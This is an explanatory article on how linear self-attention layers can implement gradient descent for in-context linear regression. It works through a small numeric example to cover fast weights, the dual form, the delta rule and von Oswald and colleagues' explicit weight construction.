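# How self-attention layers can carry out gradient descent: the explicit weight constructions and what they prove

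## In-context regression, attention layers and gradient steps

In-context learning is prediction from examples given in a neural network's input, with the network's weights unchanged. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named this ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, their paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. They put solved examples of a task in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, such as English sentences with their French translations. They then added an unsolved example and had the model continue the text, without retraining it between tasks.

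GPT-3 is a transformer, a network of the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for machine translation. Language is an awkward place to study how a transformer learns from its prompt, because the right continuation of a text rarely follows from a formula. Most of the theory therefore replaces sentences with numbers. Here is a prompt of that kind, small enough to work through by hand:

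- first context example: x₁ = (1, 0), with label y₁ = 2
- second context example: x₂ = (1, 1), with label y₂ = 3
- query: x_q = (1, 2), label missing

A context example is a pair (x, y) that the network can learn from, and the query is the input whose label it must predict. Suppose a linear rule y = w·x produced the labels. Then the first example shows that the first entry of w is 2, and the second shows that the two entries add up to 3. So w = (2, 1), and the correct label for the query is 4.

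### Why fixed weights are a puzzle

Ordinary regression software arrives at 4 by adjusting w until it fits the examples. A trained transformer can't adjust its weights to fit them, because its training ended before anyone wrote the prompt. If the labels had come from w = (−1, 5), the right answer for the same query would have been 9, and the same transformer weights would have to produce it.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on random linear functions of 20 variables and found that its predictions on unseen functions came close to those of least squares, the textbook method. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, compared trained transformers with several textbook predictors and also found that ordinary least squares was the closest match.

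Garg and colleagues could rule out that their network handled new linear functions merely by looking up similar ones from training. The network was trained on 32 million random weight vectors, and using the best of those for a new prompt would leave an expected error of about 0.2. Given 40 context examples, the network's error was below 0.001. The matter was less clear for language models, and Brown and colleagues deliberately defined "in-context learning" to cover both learning a new task from the prompt and recognising one already seen in training.

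If the weights cannot change, the fitted function must be stored somewhere else. The obvious candidate is the activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output, which differ for every prompt. Akyürek and colleagues proposed that a transformer encodes a smaller model in its activations and trains that model on the context examples during a forward pass, which is one run from input to output. The weights of this smaller model are the implicit weights, written W from here on. Each prompt has its own W, which is not kept after the prompt is processed.

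The setup therefore involves two losses. The training loss is the network's average prediction error over many prompts, and training reduces it by changing the network's own weights. The in-context loss is the error of a candidate W on the examples in a single prompt. The hypothesis is that a network trained to reduce the training loss ends up with a forward pass that reduces the in-context loss.

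### What an attention layer computes

A transformer operates on a sequence of vectors, its tokens. In a language model each token stands for a piece of text. For regression the tokens can hold the data directly, and von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, put each context example into one token eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), with a zero in place of the query's missing label. The prompt above becomes (1, 0, 2), (1, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 0). (Garg and colleagues, like Akyürek and colleagues, gave x and y separate tokens. That is closer to how text arrives, but the network then has to pair them up first.)

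Attention is the part of the network that moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token by three matrices to get three new vectors:

- the key, kᵢ = W_K eᵢ
- the value, vᵢ = W_V eᵢ
- the query vector, qᵢ = W_Q eᵢ

The term "query vector" is confusing here because every token has one, including the context examples, but only one token holds the query.

To update token j, the layer takes the dot product of its query vector with the key of each token i. The dot products become weights, and the layer adds up the values using those weights. In standard, or softmax, attention the weights are exponentials scaled to sum to one:

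aᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢ·qⱼ) / Σₗ exp(kₗ·qⱼ)

eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ aᵢⱼ vᵢ

The projection matrix P maps the weighted sum of values back into the space of the tokens. The eⱼ on the right-hand side is the skip connection, which means the layer adds its result to the old token instead of replacing it. Gradient descent also works this way, adding a correction to the current weights.

Vaswani and colleagues divided each dot product by the square root of the key's dimension because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. W_Q can absorb this constant factor, so the formula above omits it. They also ran several sets of these matrices in parallel, each set being one attention head. A layer consists of attention followed by a small feed-forward network that processes every token separately, each with a skip connection, plus a normalisation step. The original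 transformer stacked six layers in each of its two halves, and the largest GPT-3 has 96. Many of the constructions discussed later use only attention and the skip connection.

Linear self-attention drops the exponentials and the normalisation, so that each value simply gets its dot product as its weight:

eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·qⱼ)

von Oswald and colleagues describe this as their only departure from the standard attention layer. It is not a small one, as the running example shows. Choose W_K and W_Q so that keys and query vectors are just the x part of each token, choose W_V so that values are just the label, and sum over the two context examples only. For the query, the dot products are x₁·x_q = 1 and x₂·x_q = 3.

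| | weight on label 2 | weight on label 3 | weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax attention | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.88 |
| linear self-attention | 1 | 3 | 11 |

The softmax result is an average, so before the projection it always lies between the smallest and largest labels. The right answer, 4, is outside that range. Linear self-attention can produce values outside the range, but it doesn't limit their size, and its output of 11 is far too large as it stands.

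### Least squares and one gradient step

Linear regression is the standard test case because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, puts it, the statistically natural answers are known. Whatever a network predicts, one can compare it with what a given method would have predicted from the same examples. The usual measure of fit, and the in-context loss for most of what follows, is the least-squares loss over the N context examples:

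L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

The labels here are single numbers, so W is a row with one entry per input coordinate. The factor ½ only cancels the 2 from differentiation.

The gradient of L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

∇L(W) = (1/N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Gradient descent moves W a little way in the opposite direction. How far depends on the learning rate η, a positive number that the user chooses. One step changes W by

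ΔW = −η ∇L(W) = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − W xᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The bracket yᵢ − W xᵢ is the residual, the label minus the current prediction. Each example changes W along its own input xᵢ, in proportion to its residual, so an example that W already fits contributes nothing.

Take η = 1 and start from W = (0, 0). Every prediction is then zero and every residual equals its label.

| Context example | Residual | Residual times x |
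|---|---|---|
| x₁ = (1, 0), y₁ = 2 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| x₂ = (1, 1), y₂ = 3 | 3 | (3, 3) |
| Average | | (2.5, 1.5) |

After one step, W = (2.5, 1.5), and the prediction for the query is 2.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 5.5. The step reduces the in-context loss from 3.25 to about 0.31, but the prediction is 1.5 too high.

The overshoot comes from the inputs. With a zero start and η = 1, the step returns the average of yᵢxᵢ. That average equals the true w only when the coordinates of the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of one, and here they are correlated (the second input is large in both coordinates). Garg and colleagues used this average as a baseline because it might be easier for a transformer to encode than least squares, which requires a matrix inverse. Their trained network did far better than the baseline, so a single plain gradient step cannot fully explain what that network computes.

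Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, explains why we might expect a transformer to use gradient descent even though least squares has an exact solution. Attention multiplies parts of the input together, and a gradient step on a linear regression problem needs such products. The exact solution also needs division, because it involves an inverse. Gradient descent approaches the result of that division through repeated multiplication and addition, so a network can approximate the exact solution with attention alone, without another component to do the division.

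The running example already contains the link. The linear self-attention above gave 11 for the query. Set the projection to multiply by ½, which is η/N, and the result is 5.5, the same number that the gradient step produced. The agreement is no accident, because for a zero start the prediction after one step is

ΔW x_q = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

which is a sum of labels weighted by dot products.

### Constructions and trained networks

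A construction is an explicit choice of weights under which a network provably computes a stated algorithm. To produce one, a researcher picks the algorithm, decides how the tokens encode the examples, writes down the matrices entry by entry, and checks by algebra that the network's output equals the algorithm's. Von Oswald and colleagues did this for one gradient step from any starting W, using a single layer of linear self-attention. The argument involves no training or data, and its conclusion holds for every prompt of the right form.

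The other way to study the question is to train a network and inspect it, by comparing its predictions with those of known algorithms, looking for intermediate quantities in its activations, or reading its weights. This gives evidence about a network that training actually produced, but the evidence covers one set-up at a time and often fits several explanations. If a trained network outputs 4 in the running example, it might have run many gradient steps or inverted a matrix, since both give 4. An output of 5.5 would be much more informative, because few sensible methods other than a single gradient step make that error.

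A construction has the opposite weakness. It shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. The early papers make this distinction. Akyürek and colleagues say that their proofs bound the network size that suffices to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it, and von Oswald and colleagues discuss what self-attention can emulate and what trained transformers do in separate sections. Several years later, Hagiwara still calls it unclear whether training produces the gradient-descent solutions that many papers have constructed.

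Mathematicians had already proved transformers to be universal, meaning roughly that a large enough one can approximate any reasonable function from sequences to sequences. Explicit constructions are still useful because they show what size of network is enough for a particular computation. Akyürek and colleagues point out that universality proofs generally require very high numerical precision, very deep networks or an external memory tape, none of which seems to play a part when real models learn in context. Their construction performs a gradient step on one context example with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows only in proportion to the number of input coordinates, which is well within the size of networks that people train.

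## Linear attention as a weight matrix updated by the context

In the running example, one layer of linear self-attention and one gradient step gave the same prediction, 5.5. Rearranging the attention formula shows that they also share the weights behind that prediction. Leave aside the projection P and the skip connection. For a token with query vector q, the layer then computes

Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q) = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀ q) = Σᵢ (vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q

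The first equality holds because a dot product can be written as a matrix product. The second holds because matrix multiplication is associative, and the third because every term contains the same q, which can be factored out of the sum. The sum left in front of q is the matrix W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ. Each term vᵢ kᵢᵀ is an outer product, a matrix containing the product of each entry of vᵢ with each entry of kᵢ. W depends on the context but not on q, and its size doesn't depend on the number of examples in the context.

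In the example, the values are 2 and 3 and the keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so W = 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3). Applying W to the query (1, 2) gives 11, as before. Multiplying W by the projection's ½ gives (2.5, 1.5), the same weight vector that one gradient step from zero produced.

A layer that reads its tokens in order can build this matrix as it goes:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

Linear attention can discard each key and value after using them to update the weight matrix. Softmax attention has to keep them all, because it takes the exponential of the dot product of kᵢ and q, so q can't be factored out of the sum. (The kernel version of the argument avoids this problem by using feature vectors.) Linear attention therefore does a constant amount of computation per token, while the computation per token in softmax attention grows with the length of the text.

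### Fast weight programmers

Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed almost the same computation in the early 1990s, as Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, pointed out. His systems consisted of two networks. The first, or slow, network learned by gradient descent in the usual way, and its outputs were changes to the weights of the second, or fast, network. For an input x, one version from 1991 computed

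a = W_a x, b = W_b x, W ← σ(W + a bᵀ), y = W x

where σ is an activation function. Remove σ, let a projection W_Q x take the place of x in the last step, and the result is linear self-attention with a as the value and b as the key. The matrices W_K, W_V and W_Q are the slow weights, which stay fixed after training. W holds the fast weights, which the network builds afresh for every input. Some linear transformers also divide their output by a running total of key similarities, and the equivalence leaves out that normalisation.

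Outer products let one network update another's weight matrix without outputting every entry, which would require a very large output layer. The network outputs only two vectors, and their outer product gives the update (Irie and Gershman, 2025, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*). For a 128 by 128 matrix, that means 256 numbers instead of 16,384.

Storing pairs of patterns as a sum of outer products was already an old idea in 1991. Schlag and colleagues trace it through Kohonen's associative memories of 1972 back to Steinbuch's work of 1961. Those systems applied a fixed rule to patterns they were given, whereas Schmidhuber's slow network learned what to store. In 1993 he described a recurrent version in terms of "internal spotlights of attention".

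If W is used as a memory, reading it with a stored key is guaranteed to return that key's value only if the key has length one and is orthogonal to all the other keys. In the example, W = (5, 3) returns 5 for the key (1, 0), whose value was 2. The extra 3 is interference from the second example, whose key is not orthogonal to the first. At most d nonzero keys with d entries can be mutually orthogonal, so a long enough text must cause such interference.

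### The dual form

The same algebra turns a trained layer into attention. Take any linear layer y = Wx inside a network, starting from weights W₀, and train it by gradient descent. For each training input xₜ, backpropagation supplies the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Multiply that by minus the learning rate and call the result eₜ, the error signal. The weight update for this input is the outer product eₜ xₜᵀ, so after T updates

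W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜ xₜᵀ

and for a new input x the layer returns

W x = W₀ x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜ·x)

The second term is linear attention over the training history, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and x as the query. This is the dual form of the layer. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) credit it to Aizerman and colleagues, who published it in 1964 for the perceptron, an early single-layer classifier. Irie and colleagues state that none of the mathematics in their paper is new.

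The identity is exact for any loss and any number of steps. After one step on the running example, the stored error signals are 1 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂ (half of each residual, since there are two examples). The query's dot products with x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 3, so the prediction is 1·1 + 1.5·3 = 5.5. The residuals are now −0.5 and −1, so a second step adds two more error signals, −0.25 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. The prediction becomes 5.5 − 0.25·1 − 0.5·3 = 3.75, much closer to the correct value of 4.

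Each step adds every example to the list again, so the list soon becomes far larger than W, which makes the dual form impractical for running a network. Irie and colleagues used it to find which training examples contributed most to a given prediction. The dual form also shows that an input orthogonal to every training input gives W₀ x, the same output as before training.

The second pair of error signals depends on the weights after the first step. An attention layer computes each value from a single token, vᵢ = W_V eᵢ (here eᵢ is the token, not an error signal), and that token contains no up-to-date residual unless an earlier layer added one. A single linear attention layer can therefore match one gradient step far more easily than two.

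### Demonstrations as "meta-gradients"

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the dual form to language models. They divided the prompt into the demonstrations, which are the solved examples, and the text of the question that follows. They then removed the softmax and the scaling factor from the attention formula. Write x′ᵢ for the demonstration tokens. The attention output splits into two parts:

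W_ZSL q + Σᵢ (W_V x′ᵢ)(W_K x′ᵢ)ᵀ q = (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL) q

W_ZSL is the fast weight matrix that the question would produce alone, with no examples (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning). ΔW_ICL is what the demonstrations add to it. Dai and colleagues set this beside the dual form, noticed that the values W_V x′ᵢ occupy the place of the error signals, and named them "meta-gradients". On their account, a language model computes these meta-gradients during the forward pass and applies them through attention, so that in-context learning is a kind of implicit finetuning. (Finetuning is further training of a finished model's weights on new examples.)

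The algebra is correct for linear attention, but the name given to W_V x′ᵢ is a problem. In the dual form, an error signal comes from differentiating a loss, whereas W_V x′ᵢ is a token multiplied by a fixed matrix. The derivation includes no loss whose gradient would be W_V x′ᵢ, and Dai and colleagues themselves introduce the term as an analogy.

They supported the claim with experiments on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text-classification tasks. In-context learning correctly classified more than 85% of the cases that finetuning had corrected. The two methods also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, against roughly zero for random changes. But their accuracies often differed widely. On a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model scored 70.5%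 without examples, 73.9% after finetuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt.

Part of the similarity may have little to do with learning. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) compared scores of this kind with scores from untrained transformers. A modified gradient descent generally matched in-context learning better than ordinary gradient descent did, but its scores on attention outputs were mostly only slightly better than those of the untrained networks. Its scores on a measure of attention weights were much better. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) also tested pretrained models and found a clear gap between in-context learning and gradient descent on all three of its measures.

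### The loss behind each update rule

If adding vₜ kₜᵀ to a matrix is a gradient step, there must be a loss that it descends. Irie and Gershman list such losses for a whole family of attention-like layers. For the additive rule, the loss at token t is

L(W) = −vₜᵀ W kₜ

Its gradient with respect to W is −vₜ kₜᵀ, so a gradient descent step with learning rate 1 adds vₜ kₜᵀ to W. The loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as W kₜ grows in the direction of vₜ. Since the gradient doesn't depend on W, the layer adds the same update whether or not the memory already holds the pair. If a pair is written twice under a key of length one, retrieving it gives 2v.

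Schlag and colleagues replaced this rule with the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff had published in 1960 as a way to train simple networks. Its loss is the squared error of the memory's output:

L(W) = ½ ‖W kₜ − vₜ‖²

The gradient is (W kₜ − vₜ) kₜᵀ, and a step with learning rate βₜ gives

W ← W + βₜ (vₜ − W kₜ) kₜᵀ

The layer first computes what W currently returns for the new key, then adds only the difference between that and the new value to what W stores for the key, scaled by a learning rate βₜ. A linear attention layer with this rule is called DeltaNet. Apart from the learning rate, the update is the residual times the input, as in least-squares gradient descent on one example at a time. The slow weights also compute βₜ from the current token, so training can make some tokens change W a lot and others hardly at all.

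After a single write, the output for the key kₜ has moved from its old value, W kₜ, towards vₜ by a fraction βₜ‖kₜ‖² of the error. If that fraction is 1, the memory now returns vₜ exactly. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) gives an algorithm for a typical DeltaNet layer, which rescales every key to length one, so the fraction is βₜ.

The two keys of the running example have squared lengths 1 and 2, so the delta rule corrects each error in full with β = 1 for the first write and β = ½ for the second. Starting from W = (0, 0), both the additive rule and the delta rule give (2, 0) after the first example. For the second example, the additive rule adds 3·(1, 1), whatever W already returns for that key, and gives (5, 3). Under the delta rule, W returns 2 at (1, 1) and the target is 3, so the residual is 1. The rule adds ½·1·(1, 1) and gives (2.5, 0.5).

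| | W | output at x₁ (label 2) | output at x₂ (label 3) | output at the query (label 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| additive, one pass | (5, 3) | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| delta, one pass | (2.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| additive, two passes | (10, 6) | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| delta, two passes | (2.25, 0.75) | 2.25 | 3 | 3.75 |

The delta rule still has interference. Correcting the output at x₂ pushed the output at x₁ from 2 to 2.5 because the keys overlap. If the same examples are repeated, each pass halves the remaining error and W approaches the true rule, (2, 1), while the additive memory keeps growing. Some later designs solve the whole regression at every token instead of taking a step towards the solution.

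The correction also helps on real text. In *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), Irie, Schlag and colleagues trained 44-million-weight language models on Wikipedia articles and compared their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word (lower is better). The softmax transformer reached 34.1, the linear transformer with the additive rule 38.3, and DeltaNet 35.2. Changing the update rule closed about three quarters of the gap between the linear and softmax transformers.

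Another remedy is to let earlier writes fade. Models such as RetNet and Mamba2 multiply W by a factor λ below 1 before each write. This is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss of (1 − λ)/2 times the sum of the squared entries of W, which gives the linear loss a minimum. Gated DeltaNet combines this fading with the delta rule.

### Why the bare identity says nothing about learning

The loss −vᵀWk looks suspicious, and for good reason. Nobody chose it because it described a task. It is what one gets by starting from the update and working backwards, and that trick works for every additive update. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, say so about a result of their own. Take any sequence of matrices Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + Gᵢ, whatever the Gᵢ may be. For any learning rate h, it is gradient descent on the losses

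Lᵢ(W) = −trace(Gᵢᵀ W) / h

The trace here is the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices, so its gradient is Gᵢ. The formula holds even if the Gᵢ are random.

The running example shows that a layer can take gradient steps on −vᵀWk without using the labels. Suppose W_V copies the first entry of x instead of the label. Both values are then 1, the fast weight matrix is (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), and the output for the query is 4. That happens to be the right answer, but the output would still be 4 if the labels had come from a different rule.

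The identity also holds for a layer with random weights, so it isn't evidence that a network has learned to learn. It becomes a testable claim once we fix the targets and the loss before looking at the layer. For in-context regression, the natural choice is the labels as targets and the least-squares loss over the context examples. A layer with implicit initial weights W₀ then passes only if its values contain the residuals yᵢ − W₀xᵢ and its keys contain the inputs, up to constant factors. Hardly any setting of W_K and W_V meets this condition. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed one that does, which shows that a layer can carry out gradient descent on this loss. Dai and colleagues' derivation doesn't show that.

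Work on test-time training reaches the same conclusion from the opposite direction. Designers give a layer a small inner model and train it with one explicit gradient step per token, on a loss they choose. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) proves that one such step, followed by a read-out, has the form of linear attention if the inner model ends in a linear layer. The value is −η times the derivative of the loss with respect to the inner model's output. Every differentiable loss produces this form, so we can identify the loss a layer descends only from how the values depend on the labels.

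### Context as a change to the feed-forward weights

Dherin and colleagues' main theorem is about the feed-forward network that comes after attention, and it needs neither linear attention nor a prompt made of (x, y) pairs. Let A(C, x) be the attention layer's output for a token x with context C, and A(x) its output for the same token alone. The feed-forward network starts by multiplying this output by a weight matrix M. The theorem supplies a change ΔM with which the network gives the same output without the context as it gave with it:

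(M + ΔM) A(x) = M A(C, x)

ΔM = M (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔM by A(x) gives the missing difference, M(A(C, x) − A(x)), because A(x)ᵀA(x) cancels the denominator. ΔM is a single outer product, so it has rank one. Of all the matrices that satisfy the equation, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. The paper's version also covers removing only part of the context.

The conditions are mild:

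- A(x) must not be zero.
- In a block with skip connections, a change to M isn't enough. The block's final bias must also change, by A(C, x) − A(x).
- In a stack of layers, every layer needs its own change, and no layer's A may be zero.
- ΔM is valid for one token x. A different token needs a different ΔM.

Dherin and colleagues checked the identity on a 10-layer softmax transformer trained on linear regression, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

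This result is exact, whereas Dai and colleagues had to drop the softmax. It is much less surprising than it sounds, because the equation requires a matrix that sends one given non-zero vector to another, and such a matrix always exists. The proof doesn't use attention. The theorem holds equally for a recurrent network in place of attention, for a prompt that contains no task, and for any weights, "including initialization" as the paper puts it. The paper also states clearly that the network never computes the weight change ΔM, which belongs to a different computation with the same output.

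The last condition in the list distinguishes ΔM from fast weights. Linear attention builds one matrix from the context and uses it for every query, whereas ΔM must be recomputed for each query and so isn't a predictor fitted to the prompt. For a one-layer transformer, Dherin and colleagues averaged over queries by fitting a single weight change per prompt to as many as 100 sample queries. The fitted change worked better on new queries as the number of samples grew, but it is still an approximation.

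Their experiments are more informative than the theorem because the results could have been different. They fed a trained transformer its regression examples one at a time, computed ΔM after each, and separately finetuned the same weights on the same examples. The two procedures lowered the test error in much the same way, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. In another test, they replaced attention with a recurrent layer of comparable size. ΔM changed less and less as examples accumulated with attention but never stabilized with the recurrent layer, although the theorem covers both.

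### Delta-rule layers in current language models

A DeltaNet layer performs a gradient step by design. For some years, these layers were limited to small models because each delta-rule update depends on the result of the previous one, which makes it hard to train on many tokens in parallel. According to Irie and Gershman, Yang and colleagues found an efficient parallel method only in 2024.

Large models followed soon after. Alibaba's Qwen team used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-weight model from 2025, as Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, recounts. He found it unconvincing, since it did worse than a 32-billion-weight predecessor, but it had also trained on less than half as much text. Its successor uses the same kind of layer at every size for which model cards are at hand here:

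| Model | Layers | Gated DeltaNet | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The counts follow from the layouts Qwen gives for the smallest, middle and largest models, which all repeat three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. A mirrored copy of Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* documentation lists Qwen3.6 models with the same architecture.

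The update in these layers is

W ← λₜ W + βₜ (vₜ − λₜ W kₜ) kₜᵀ

with both λₜ and βₜ computed from the input. *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes them as a retention gate, which sets how much of the old memory survives, and a write gate, which sets how far the memory moves towards the new value. The remaining softmax layers make up for what a fixed-size memory does badly. Irie and Gershman report that transformers still beat fast-weight models by a wide margin when a task requires retrieving an exact item from the text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning post-training, says that a ratio of seven to one lost recall and that one to one wasted memory on stored keys and values.

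The loss is built into the update of a Gated DeltaNet layer. At every token, even before training, the layer takes a gradient step on a squared error plus a penalty that accounts for the fading. Training determines what the layer fits, because the slow weights produce both kₜ and vₜ, and the squared error measures only how far the memory's output for kₜ is from vₜ. If the key carries an example's input and the value carries its label, the layer is doing regression on the prompt, but if the key carries one word and the value carries the next, the same update fills in a lookup table.

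## One linear attention layer as one gradient step on least squares

In their Proposition 1, von Oswald and colleagues gave matrices that put the inputs in the keys and the residuals in the values, up to constant factors, as a gradient step on the least-squares loss requires. The tokens are again eⱼ = (xⱼ, yⱼ), and the step starts from implicit weights W₀, which can be any matrix of the right shape. In block form, with a semicolon between the upper and the lower row, the matrices are:

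- W_K = W_Q = [I, 0; 0, 0], which keeps the x part of a token and puts a zero in place of the label
- W_V = [0, 0; W₀, −I], which puts zeros in place of x and W₀x − y in place of the label
- P = (η/N) I, which multiplies everything by the learning rate and divides it by the number of context examples

Here I is an identity matrix and each 0 is a block of zeros. In the running example all of these matrices are 3 by 3, because a token has two input entries and one label.

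### Multiplying out the matrices

The value of context example i is (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ), which is minus its residual with some zeros in front. Its key is (xᵢ, 0) and the query vector of token j is (xⱼ, 0), so their dot product is xᵢ·xⱼ. With the sum over the context examples only, the formula for linear self-attention becomes

(xⱼ, yⱼ) ← (xⱼ, yⱼ) + (η/N) Σᵢ (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ)

The x part stays as it was. In the label part, xⱼ factors out of the sum and leaves (η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ. That is the weight change ΔW of one gradient step with its sign reversed, so the layer computes

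(xⱼ, yⱼ) ← (xⱼ, yⱼ − ΔW xⱼ)

This completes the proof, which requires no approximation and no assumption about where the examples came from. It also holds when each label has several entries.

The running example uses W₀ = (0, 0) and η = 1, so the values hold −2 and −3, and P multiplies by ½. In the table, the label slot is the last entry of a token, which initially holds y.

| Token | Dot product with x₁ | Dot product with x₂ | ΔW x | Label slot before | Label slot after |
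|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first example | 1 | 1 | (2·1 + 3·1)/2 = 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| second example | 1 | 2 | (2·1 + 3·2)/2 = 4 | 3 | −1 |
| query | 1 | 3 | (2·1 + 3·3)/2 = 5.5 | 0 | −5.5 |

Apart from its sign, the query's slot holds the 5.5 that the hand-computed gradient step gave.

### The layer changes the labels

Ordinary gradient descent leaves the data alone and changes W. The layer has no W among its tokens to change, so it changes the labels, which has the same effect on the errors:

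(W₀ + ΔW)xᵢ − yᵢ = W₀xᵢ − (yᵢ − ΔW xᵢ)

The left side has the new weights with the old labels, and the right side has the old weights with the new labels. The two sides are equal for every example, so the in-context loss is equal too. Von Oswald and colleagues summarize this as "data, and not weights, are updated".

When the initial weights are zero, the right-hand side is minus the new label, so the label slot holds the residual itself. The −0.5 and −1 in the table are the residuals after one step, and they give a loss of (0.25 + 1)/4 ≈ 0.31, matching the value found earlier.

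When W₀ is not zero, the slot holds the updated residual plus W₀xⱼ. For example, W₀ = (1, 1) predicts 1 for the first example and 2 for the second. Both residuals are 1, so ΔW = (1, 0.5), and the layer changes the labels from 2 and 3 to 1 and 1.5. Subtracting W₀xⱼ gives 0 and −0.5, the residuals under the new weights (2, 1.5). The layer doesn't need to do this subtraction because W_V does it in any later layer with the same matrices.

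No token contains the implicit weights. A program that runs linear attention as a recurrence does build −ΔW, but it uses it only to compute this layer's outputs, and the next layer receives only the tokens. One can still recover the implicit weights from the layer's outputs. If the initial weights are zero, the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 2.5 and 1.5 after the change of sign, which are the two entries of W. Von Oswald and colleagues did the equivalent with trained layers by differentiating the prediction with respect to the query.

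### The query's slot and the change of sign

A layer applies the same matrices to every token, so it also subtracts ΔW x from the query's slot. This is right for a context example, because the part of the label that W now accounts for should be removed. The sign is wrong for the query, whose prediction should increase by ΔW x_q. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore start the query's slot at −W₀x_q. The layer turns it into −(W₀ + ΔW)x_q, and a final multiplication by −1 gives the prediction. Transformers normally end in a projection matrix, which can include the −1. In effect, the query is an example whose label is zero, and its slot holds the residual 0 − W x_q.

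With W₀ = (1, 1), the slot starts at −3 and the layer subtracts 2, giving −5. Flipping the sign gives a prediction of 5. The same gradient step by hand changes the weights to (2, 1.5), which gives the same prediction, (2, 1.5)·(1, 2) = 5.

If we needed only the query's prediction and started from zero, we could avoid the change of sign by putting +I in W_V. The query's slot would then become 5.5. But the labels of the context examples would become 4.5 and 7, which are not residuals, so a further layer would have no residuals to use.

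The sum in the construction runs over the context examples only, whereas standard self-attention also includes the query among its keys and values. When W₀ = 0, this makes no difference because the query's value is zero. When W₀ = (1, 1), the query's value would be 6 and its dot product with itself 5, so including it would add 15 to the slot and change the prediction from 5 to −10. The prediction would also no longer be linear in the query. Von Oswald and colleagues exclude the query from the sum but say the restriction can be dropped when W₀ is close to zero, as it was in their experiments when training began from small weights.

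### What the construction leaves free

The four matrices enter the layer's update only through two products:

eⱼ ← eⱼ + (P W_V)(Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ)(W_Kᵀ W_Q) eⱼ

Any other matrices with the same products P W_V and W_Kᵀ W_Q give the same layer. Multiplying one product by a nonzero number s and dividing the other by s also leaves the layer unchanged. A layer could therefore implement a gradient step even if its W_K looks nothing like an identity matrix. When von Oswald and colleagues compared trained weights with the construction, they compared these products after correcting their scale.

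In the running example with a zero start, the only nonzero entry of P W_V is −½ in the bottom right corner, and the only nonzero entries of W_Kᵀ W_Q are two ones.

The −½ includes the learning rate and the number of examples, so both are the same for every prompt. If we list the two examples twice, a true gradient step still predicts 5.5, because the gradient is an average. The layer adds up four terms but still multiplies by ½, so it predicts 11. The scale of the inputs also matters. If every input doubles and the rule w = (2, 1) stays the same, the correct answer for the query doubles from 4 to 8. But the labels double and the dot products quadruple, so the prediction grows eightfold, to 44. Someone running gradient descent by hand could lower the learning rate, but the layer's rate is fixed by its weights. In tests by von Oswald and colleagues, the error of a trained layer grew quickly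 on inputs larger than those in training, as did the error of gradient descent with a fixed learning rate.

The gradient step does not require attention. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) restates the result for layers without bias terms and reports that gated recurrent networks, which read the prompt one token at a time, also learned to carry out this step from zero.

### Starting from somewhere other than zero

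W₀ is used in W_V to compute residuals and in the query's slot, which must start at −W₀x_q. W_V can store W₀ because it is a weight matrix, but filling the query's slot requires whoever writes the prompt to know W₀ and compute the initial prediction beforehand. Prompts usually have a zero in that slot. With a zero there and W₀ = (1, 1), the layer's answer would be ΔW x_q = 2 instead of 5, because the initial prediction is missing and only the correction remains.

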